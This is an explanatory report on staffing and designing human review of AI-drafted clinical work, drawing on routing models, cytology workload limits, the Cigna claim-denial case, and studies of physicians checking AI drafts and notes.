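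An organisation could avoid the swings in workload by reviewing a fixed share of outputs, such as the 20% with the lowest scores. This wouldn't help much if nearly every score was close to 1, because the ranking would then be mostly noise. It is safer to rerun the test whenever the prompt, model or scoring method changes, and to check how many known errors the rule sends to people. UK government guidance recommends testing the triggers that send a case to a human.

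### Several reviewers with limited time

The rules so far decide whether a person should see an output. A clinic with nurses, pharmacists and physicians also has to decide which person, and none of them can take everything. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, treat this as an optimisation problem. In a simple form, let

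- *cᵢ* be the cost of a mistake on output *i*,
- *eᵢⱼ* be the probability that reviewer *j* makes a mistake on it,
- *Hⱼ* be the number of outputs that reviewer *j* can take, and
- *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if output *i* goes to reviewer *j*, and 0 otherwise.

The organisation chooses the assignments *xᵢⱼ* that minimise the total expected cost

Σᵢ Σⱼ *cᵢ eᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ*

while giving each output to exactly one reviewer (Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* = 1) and keeping each reviewer within the quota (Σᵢ *xᵢⱼ* ≤ *Hⱼ*). The AI can count as one of the reviewers, with a very large quota. Without quotas, each output would simply go to whoever was least likely to get it wrong, and a reviewer who was best at everything would get all the work.

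Suppose a clinic has one batch of drafts with 100 dosing errors and another with 100 copying errors, such as a date that doesn't match the patient's record. A specialist and a generalist can each review one batch.

| Reviewer | Detects dosing errors | Detects copying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 60% |
| Generalist | 50% | 55% |

If the specialist takes the dosing batch, the two reviewers catch 90 + 55 = 145 errors, compared with 60 + 50 = 110 if they swap. The specialist is better at both checks, but by 40 percentage points on dosing and only five on copying, so the specialist is far more useful on dosing. Splitting both batches evenly between them would catch 127.5 errors on average.

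If a missed copying error were more than eight times as serious as a missed dosing error, the specialist should take the copying batch instead, because 5 × 8 = 40. If the specialist could take both batches, the total would rise only from 145 to 150. A clinic with these detection rates would probably do better to spend money on improving how both reviewers check for copying errors than on more specialist time.

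Sorting by type doesn't have to be perfect either. If a fifth of the errors in each batch went to the wrong reviewer, the pair would still catch 138. Sorting by type is also much easier than confidence-based routing, because software only has to recognise that a draft mentions a dose, not predict whether the dose is wrong.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the same principle holds in general. With two reviewers, the best policy gives the first one the tasks on which their advantage over the second is largest, until the first reviewer's quota is full. With more reviewers, the policy subtracts a "shadow price" for each reviewer from their expected accuracy on a task, then assigns the task to the reviewer with the highest result. In the example, if the specialist's shadow price is 20 points, the specialist scores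 70 against the other reviewer's 50 on dosing, and 40 against 55 on copying, so the specialist gets the dosing batch and the other reviewer gets the copying batch.

The calculation needs accurate detection rates for each type of error, which the clinic would have to measure with planted errors. It leaves out false alarms unless the costs include them. It also measures a quota by the number of outputs, although some outputs take much longer to check than others.

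### How the methods developed

Alves and colleagues trace the field to Chow's 1970 work on systems that decline to answer when unsure. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with first training a predictor together with its rule for declining, in 2016. These systems ignored how good the human was. In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", in which the system also accounts for the human's likely errors. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the original training method might not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data, and proposed one that would. Verma and colleagues extended this guarantee to several experts in 2023.

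The methods for several experts generally assumed that every expert had judged every training case, but a clinic usually has only one reviewer's decision per draft. They also ignored quotas. Alves and colleagues trained a single model to predict whether a given analyst would be right about a given case, using one analyst's decision per case. They then used a separate program to find the best assignment for each batch of cases, with quotas that could change from day to day. They also argue against training the AI only on the cases it is likely to keep, because if a reviewer is off sick, the AI has to handle cases it wasn't trained on.

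They tested the method on bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. But the applications and the nine fraud analysts were synthetic, and the analysts' mistakes followed a formula based on the details of each case. Real analysts' mistakes may be much harder to predict.

Wu and colleagues instead learn each reviewer's strengths during the work. Their system penalizes any reviewer who is ahead of quota. Suppose the specialist and the generalist should each get half the drafts, and three dosing drafts arrive in a row. With the settings in the paper's main experiments, the specialist's score starts at 0.90, then falls to 0.65 and 0.40 as the penalty grows. The generalist's score stays at 0.50, so the third draft goes to the generalist. If a copying draft comes next, it would have been better to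 give the third dosing draft to the specialist. Assigning drafts in moderate-sized batches avoids some of these mistakes and led to slightly fewer errors in their tests, but people have to wait for the batch.

In those tests, routing by the content of the task beat random assignment with the same quotas. One dataset contained real people's classifications of noisy photographs, but these had been recorded earlier, from people who had never worked under the system. The system also received the correct answer immediately after each decision, whereas a clinic might learn about a missed error weeks later, or never. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which feedback arrives late and covers only the outputs that experts reviewed, and sending them another output carries a higher penalty when they are busy.

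None of these studies tested several kinds of real expert under quotas. The experiments by Jain, Shi and their colleagues involved people working on the task, but each treated its raters as one interchangeable group with no quotas. Wu and colleagues leave trials in real workplaces to future research, and note that reviewers' skill, availability and behaviour may change in response to the routing. For example, a specialist who gets only difficult dosing drafts might become better at them or get tired.

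## Setting how much each reviewer must check

A quota of checks protects patients only if reviewers have time to do them properly. Suppose a group of clinics receives 1,200 AI drafts a day, and a nurse needs six minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 120 hours. If each nurse can spend six hours a day on drafts, the clinics need 20 nurses.

With only five nurses, the clinics have 30 hours of review time a day, or 90 seconds per draft. If the nurses spent six minutes on each draft instead, they would finish only 300 a day. After five working days the backlog would be 4,500 drafts, and clearing it would take another 15 working days even if no new drafts arrived.

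*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs to check one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. The paper cites patent examination as evidence that reviewers check less thoroughly when time is short. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

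The clinics should time nurses at work to get the six-minute figure. They should also measure how many drafts need a human check, because a model's accuracy is a poor guide to this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. At six minutes per check, reviewing those shares of 1,200 drafts would take about eight nurses for the first system and six for the second.

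### Three ways to use five reviewers

Suppose 60 of the 1,200 drafts contain an error. The five nurses could glance at every draft, fully check 300 drafts chosen at random, or fully check 300 that a routing rule selects.

| Use of the 30 hours | Drafts checked | Errors among them | Detection rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 1,200 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Full check of a random sample | 300 | 15 | 80% | 12 |
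| Full check of routed drafts | 300 | 36 | 80% | About 29 |

Twenty nurses who fully checked everything would catch 48 errors. These figures exclude the time spent correcting errors and dealing with false alarms.

The number of errors, both detection rates and the 60% of errors that reach the nurses through routing are assumptions. The ranking depends on all of them except the number of errors, which matters only if it changes how well people detect errors. A quick look beats the random sample if it detects more than 20% of errors, because the sample covers a quarter of the drafts and detects 80% of the errors in them. It beats routing only if it detects more than 48%, which is 80% of the 60% that reach the nurses.

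Routing catches more errors than the quick look only if the 300 drafts contain more than 37.5% of the errors. In the experiment with questions to the UK prime minister, configurations disagreed on about a quarter of the outputs, and those outputs contained just under half of the labels that differed from the human coding. With a routing rule that good, the nurses would catch about 23 errors, still the most of the three options, compared with 12 if the rule did no better than chance.

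The 80% may be the most optimistic assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. Similarly, a reviewer may be more likely to catch a wrong dose by spending two minutes with the prescribing information than by spending six minutes rereading the draft.

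Checking a random sample catches the fewest errors, but the clinics still need a few random checks to estimate the model's error rate. If 270 routed drafts contained 54% of the errors, nurses who fully checked those drafts and 30 random ones would still catch about 27 errors.

### Why rare errors cost more to find

If 5% of drafts contain errors, a nurse who fully checks 60 drafts a day sees about three with errors. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors, the nurse sees one about every three days. Even if nurses still catch 80% of errors, each error they catch takes 25 hours of checking, up from two and a half.

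The detection rate will probably also fall. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which people checked less when errors were rare and human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. One possible reason is that a draft with a warning sign is less likely to be wrong when errors are rare. Suppose an oddly worded instruction is ten times as common in wrong drafts as in correct ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a draft with odd wording has about a one in three chance of being wrong. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about one in 20. A nurse who opens the patient's record only when an error seems at least 10% likely would open it in the first case but not in the second, even though the error is no harder to find.

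Routing can give the nurses more reason to stay alert. In the example, 12% of the routed drafts contain errors, compared with 5% of all drafts. But only 2.7% of the other 900 drafts contain errors, so anyone who checks those has less reason to stay alert.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that rare errors also make vigilance more expensive. As AI improves, a reviewer who puts in the same effort finds fewer errors, so an employer has to pay more to keep the reviewer checking carefully, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting reviewers to make any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

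A simplified example shows why. Suppose a full check costs the reviewer effort worth $3 and detects 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus *b* for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.8*p*. The reviewer has a financial reason to check only if

0.8*pb* ≥ 3.

The bonus has to be at least $75 when *p* is 5% and at least $750 when *p* is 0.5%. The employer would pay that $750 on nearly every output, since nearly all of them are correct anyway. Fining the reviewer for each missed error would cost the employer much less, but the fine would also have to rise from $75 to $750, and few people would take such a job.

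Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer controls how common they are. If 5% of the outputs in the queue contain planted errors, a reward of $75 for each one found gives the reviewer enough reason to check and costs the employer about $3 per output. Reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, so they have to look for both. The cost stays the same however rare real errors become, although reviewers spend about a twentieth of their time on outputs that nobody will use.

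The argument depends on reviewers weighing effort against pay. A nurse may check carefully out of concern for the patient, although Knowledge at Wharton doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. If vigilance is too expensive, an employer may delay adopting the AI, use it without review, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged. Supervision costs less when the AI's mistakes are predictable. For example, if nearly all of them involve doses, nurses can concentrate on those.

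*Flow-by-Flow* builds on Bastani and Cachon's analysis by pointing out that even well-motivated reviewers run out of time. Better AI can make this worse if it increases volume. If the number of drafts tripled to 3,600 a day and the error rate halved to 2.5%, errors would rise from 60 to 90 a day. Hiring helps only for a while unless it keeps pace with the review load. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth in load would help more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

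These results come from a mathematical model, not measurements. They apply to institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit as much as they like. The paper excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload. Patient messages may fall in between, because a clinic can limit how many patients it takes, but those patients can use AI to write longer and more frequent messages.

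### Limits on slides in cervical screening

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have dealt with rare errors and heavy workloads for decades. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a cytotechnologist examines them under a microscope for signs of cancer or precancer. Most slides are normal, so the work resembles checking the output of a fairly accurate AI.

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. According to Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010), the article helped bring about a 1988 US law on laboratory standards, and a workload limit became a central part of its rules. A cytotechnologist may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026),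 a document on New York's laboratory standards, has a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each.

Roberson (2012) noted in a comment to a government advisory committee that the federal rule sets 100 slides as an absolute maximum, which laboratories must not use as a performance target. A supervisor sets each cytotechnologist's personal limit based on performance and reassesses it at least every six months. As part of the evidence, a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must rescreen 10% of the negative slides, which can catch missed cases and also shows how often each screener misses them.

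Computer-assisted screening made the limit harder to apply. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) describes two devices that select parts of each slide for a person to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration approved one in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and the other in 2008 with a limit of 170. Inspectors later found that both devices had trouble identifying unsatisfactory slides and certain abnormal cells, and that laboratories were calculating workloads incorrectly.

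In 2010 regulators began counting a slide as 0.5 if the screener examines only the parts the device selects, 1 if the screener examines the whole slide without the device's selection, and 1.5 if the screener does both. The daily total must not exceed 100, so a screener who never needs to look at the whole slide can do 200 a day. If a fifth of the slides also need a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit is about 143. If half do, the limit is 100 and the device saves no time.

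The same calculation applies to AI-assisted checking of drafts. If an AI summary of the patient's record cuts a check from six minutes to three, but half the drafts still need a full check, the average is 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 minutes, so the clinics would still need 20 nurses. Even the revised count may have been too high for cytology, since in 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum of 70 slides for computer-assisted screening.

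### What rescreening finds

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, says the recommended method was to rescreen every negative or inadequate slide for 60 seconds, instead of rescreening 10% of negatives at normal speed. By 1999 all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were doing some form of rapid review. The time per slide varied between laboratories until the Welsh programme standardised it. At least two laboratories planted known positive slides to test whether their rapid reviewers found them.

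*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* combined 14 studies of rapid review. Reviewers found additional abnormalities in 0.18% of the slides, including high-grade lesions, the more serious precursors of cancer, in 0.02%. Only about 8.8% of the slides they flagged were abnormal. In 10,000 slides, rapid reviewers would flag about 200 and find 18 missed abnormalities, two of them high-grade. At a minute per slide, plus 4.8 minutes for a full examination of each flagged slide, the work would take about 183 hours, or roughly ten hours per missed abnormality and 90 per high-grade lesion.

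A full rescreen of a random 10% of the 10,000 slides would take about 80 hours. But it could find 18 missed abnormalities only if the full set contained at least 180, ten times as many as rapid review found. The studies' estimate that first screeners missed 2.0% of abnormal slides is too low unless rapid review found every one they missed.

Reviewers can detect a large share of obvious abnormalities with a quick look. In a study by Faraker and Boxer, four cytotechnologists partially screened 9,517 smears before the normal examination and detected 86% of those with abnormal cell nuclei, with individual results from 82% to 91%. If nurses could do that well in 90 seconds, a quick look at every draft would catch about 52 of the 60 errors, more than any other use of their time. But the cytotechnologists saw all the abnormal smears, including easy ones that a first reviewer would rarely leave for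 a second. Trained reviewers may also notice abnormal cells at a glance, whereas someone has to compare a dose with the patient's record to see that it is wrong.

Replacing the second reviewer with a machine was not clearly worth the money either. Relias Media's *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says* describes an early test in which PAPNET, a computerised rescreening system, was slightly more accurate than manual rescreening but cost 20 to 30 times as much. Computing is far cheaper now, so that ratio is out of date, but organisations comparing options should still consider the cost of each additional error caught as well as the detection rate.

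### Sign-off in seconds at Cigna

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly denied claims far faster than any cytotechnologist could legally screen slides. Cigna used software called PxDx to identify claims it could deny because the treatment did not suit the diagnosis. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) describes a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and could do so without opening the patient's file.

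Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 30,000 hours at six minutes each. The six-minute reviews would require about 125 doctors reviewing six hours a day for 40 working days.

Cigna called the investigation misleading. The company said the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care, and that most patients paid nothing extra when it denied a claim. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, similar to what government health programmes use. It also said the software used neither AI nor an algorithm.

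If PxDx only compared codes with a list, a doctor may have had little to check in each claim, so the speed of the reviews does not prove that the denials were wrong. But in that case patients were relying on the accuracy of the list, and the doctor's approval added almost nothing. Someone with medical expertise could have protected them better by reviewing the list and a sample of the rejected claims.

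Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims in March 2025 and allowed others to proceed. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled the software. Drozd found that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Hilton. The ruling concerned who made the decision and did not address how long a proper review takes. SB 1120, the California law that now reserves such decisions for competent clinicians, took effect only after these denials.

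Drozd also found that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the software to deny their claims and they offered no evidence that it had. Patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that this can be difficult to prove. Records of how long each reviewer spent on a claim would help both sides.

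The case is still open. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order of Dismissal* (2026) removed one of the three remaining named plaintiffs, after the parties agreed. On 30 October, the other two asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

### Setting a maximum load

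*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes that organisations set a limit on how much of AI agents' work one reviewer can sustainably check in a given period, with a separate limit for each risk tier. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

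The proposal gives no figures for the limits. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests finding them in an organisation's own records, by plotting daily workload against missed errors for each type of task and setting the limit below the point where misses start to rise. Invented figures for one nurse, with errors in 5% of drafts, show what such records might look like:

| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
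|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 4.5 | 65% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best limit depends on what happens to unchecked drafts. If they go to patients anyway, 80 a day is slightly better than 60, because the nurse catches more errors in total. Going above 80 makes things worse. If every draft must wait for a nurse's approval, 60 is safer, because patients receive one error per 100 drafts instead of 1.75.

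A limit on the number of drafts can still lead nurses to rush the long ones. *Flow-by-Flow* would instead limit reviewing time and carry unfinished work over to the next period. On a day of difficult drafts, nurses would then approve fewer drafts rather than rush. The backlog stays under control only if the organisation also limits how much enters the queue.

Managers need to notice overload before it causes harm. Gradient Institute recommends tracking how long items wait in the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate or override outputs, and the share of planted errors they catch. A nurse who normally approves 10 drafts an hour and now approves 40 is spending 90 seconds on each. The drafts may have become easier, but if the nurse is also catching fewer planted errors, the clinic should reduce the load.

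Pausing the AI is most useful when the AI creates the work, as when a coding agent proposes improvements nobody urgently needs. But patients write to a clinic whether or not a model drafts the replies. If the clinic turns the drafts off, nurses have to write the replies themselves, which could take longer than checking drafts. A clinic that reaches its limit may therefore need to bring in more staff, or tell patients that non-urgent replies will take longer while nurses handle urgent messages.

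## Senior clinicians reviewing AI-drafted work

A workload limit gives physicians time to read each draft, but they may still fail to improve it. In a Google simulation study of an AI system called g-AMIE, experienced physicians' edits lowered the quality of the AI's diagnoses more often than they raised it. In another simulation, most physicians missed serious errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

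### How the g-AMIE study worked

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's AI system for medical conversations. This version asks patients about their symptoms and history by text but must not suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. A physician later reviews the case and takes responsibility for the advice, an arrangement the researchers call asynchronous oversight.

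They tested it in 60 simulated cases:

1. An actor playing a patient had a text conversation with g-AMIE. The same actor also played the case to an early-career primary care physician, and to either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. These clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice.
2. Whoever took the history wrote a clinical note, with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.
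3. A primary care physician with more than five years' experience read the draft alongside the full transcript, without knowing who had written it. The physician could edit everything except the transcript, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.
4. Independent physicians rated the notes and messages from before and after the edits.

Half the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently, and the other half involved conditions beyond that scope. The reviewing physicians and the independent raters both had a median of 12 years' experience.

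Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. The figure is approximate because it compares two separate studies. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review.

### What the edits changed

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
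|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in 20, so the apparent harm could be due to chance.

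The reviewers also had few diagnostic errors to correct. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in about 49 of the 60 cases, and an edit to a correct list of diagnoses is more likely to make it worse than better. The early-career physicians' drafts were worse, and the same reviewers improved them three times as often. Vedadi and colleagues suggest this pattern may partly be regression toward the mean.

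Reviewers shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by cutting the reasons for its diagnoses. They also added tests, sent patients to more urgent care and corrected made-up details. On balance, the edits made the recommended tests worse and the follow-up plans better.

The raters also judged only 30 of the reviewers' 60 final decisions favourably, although the reviewers had approved g-AMIE's message in 56 cases. In 26 of the other 30 cases, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in four they thought there was too little information to send one. An organisation that measured this review by its approval rate would have judged it much more favourably than the raters did.

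Still, these results don't show that patients would be safer without the review. The study measured average quality, and a reviewer who makes 13 notes slightly worse but stops one dangerous message may be worth having. The raters could also be wrong, since they were no more experienced than the reviewers and were not responsible for the case. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. They had no training in this kind of review and might do better with practice.

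The simulation may also have made the work easier for g-AMIE. The actors followed scripts with known answers, and nobody could examine them or notice whether they looked ill. Real patients may forget symptoms or describe them confusingly, which would probably give reviewers more errors to catch.

The nurse practitioners and physician assistants took better histories than the early-career physicians, kept to the ban more reliably and made better diagnoses, but their management plans were not consistently better. The nurse practitioners had a median of eight years' experience and the physician assistants six, compared with 4.5 for the physicians. But among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, those with more experience did not do significantly better than those with less.

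Vedadi and colleagues suggest that medical training may explain the difference. Physicians learn to test possible diagnoses as they ask questions, so a ban on discussing diagnoses may disrupt their usual method. So the result can't show who is better at ordinary consultations. But it is another reason not to rely on job titles, especially since the early-career physicians were more confident in their assessments and plans without being rated any better.

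### Follow-up with real patients

AMIE has since talked to real patients under a different kind of review, in which a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses.

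The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. They spoke up three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of 98 cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%. In the simulation, g-AMIE's first choice was right in 81.7% of cases. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reviewers may have more to correct in real cases than in simulated ones.

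The patients' own clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, the clinicians said they had not had a chance to read them. Those who had read them mostly found them helpful, and some said in interviews that appointments became more about verifying information than gathering it.

This study doesn't test sign-off, however, because the researchers withheld AMIE's management plans from both patients and clinicians. We therefore don't know whether a busy clinician would have caught a bad plan. Live supervision also uses a physician's time for the whole conversation, which asynchronous oversight is meant to avoid. A later study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), compared AMIE with physicians over video in 100 scenarios, but actors again played the patients.

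### Errors in draft replies to patients

Neither AMIE study measured how many known errors reviewers missed. Biro and colleagues did so in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

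- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts that contained four errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the errors. At least 13 physicians missed each one, and 15 missed a child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

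Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the drafts containing errors unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic therefore shouldn't take an edit as proof that someone checked the content.

A detection rate of one-third would greatly weaken serial review. In the earlier example, the nurse missed 200 errors, and the physician's second reading left either 20 or 100. A physician who catches a third of the 200 would leave about 133. The simulation is less informative about escalation, because a physician who knows a nurse was worried about a draft will probably read it more carefully.

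Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and physicians may take less care when the patients are fictitious. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, which may have kept the physicians more alert than usual.

### When editing saves time

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how physicians edit. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing an answer from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling the AI how to change its draft.

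When the surgeons could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 answers (23.6%). They averaged 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds when writing from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged, which must have taken them about 21 seconds each. The answers they edited took 50 seconds, so starting from a draft that needs changes may save no time. Telling the AI what to change was even slower, at 85 seconds per edited answer.

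The surgeons sometimes left in advice they would not have given. One would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the AI's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Others corrected clear mistakes, such as an instruction not to eat for six hours before surgery, when two hours is enough under local anaesthetic.

Despite this, other surgeons rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. They considered seven of the 144 edited drafts harmful, compared with 14 of the answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch were much shorter, averaging about 90 characters, and some left out important advice. A clinic should therefore compare reviewed drafts with what its staff would write themselves, as well as with a perfect answer.

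The study can't show how many errors the surgeons missed, because nobody had planted any. A low editing rate, like a high acceptance rate, doesn't show how well they checked. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend having someone settle each disagreement between the AI and the reviewer. They cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which the human was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements.

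### Discharge notes

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers on notes instead of messages. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. The AI was a small model that the hospital could run on its own computers. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

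| Average rating | Physician alone | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

As in the g-AMIE study, editing made the drafts more concise but not more accurate, and it appeared to make them slightly less complete and correct. However, the raters saw each AI draft six times and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness, although this smaller analysis could have missed a real difference in the other ratings.

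Editing took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing. The physicians always wrote their own notes first, so they may have edited faster partly because they already knew the cases.

An audit found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians, only the least experienced left it in. This is consistent with the mammography results on experience, but it is based on one error and one physician.

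Six drafts were missing something. When the physicians wrote their own notes for those cases, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so it may not have been very important. The researchers did not report how often editors restored the missing items, so the audit can't show whether editors are better at removing invented details than at adding missing ones.

AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, are now in wide use, but *From authoring to editing* points out that the published evaluations focus on time and workload and do not measure whether clinicians catch errors. The evidence on older speech recognition software is more encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced with this software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the software is meant to transcribe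 what the clinician dictated, so its mistakes often show up as odd words. An AI scribe selects what to include, so its notes may read well even when a symptom is missing.

### Omissions and false statements

Omissions are more common than inventions in AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences by Asgari and colleagues, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

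Omissions should also be harder to catch because nothing on the page points to them. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, a reviewer may not think to look for one.

AI reviewers are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The researchers gave AI judges the notes and the transcript of the consultation, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions.

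Having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note helped, while rewording the instructions helped little. The listing method replaces "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

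If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the first version would flag about 25 of them along with 24 complete notes, and the second would flag about 37 along with 56 complete notes. Either could help a clinic choose notes for a person to check, but both would miss most of the notes with omissions.

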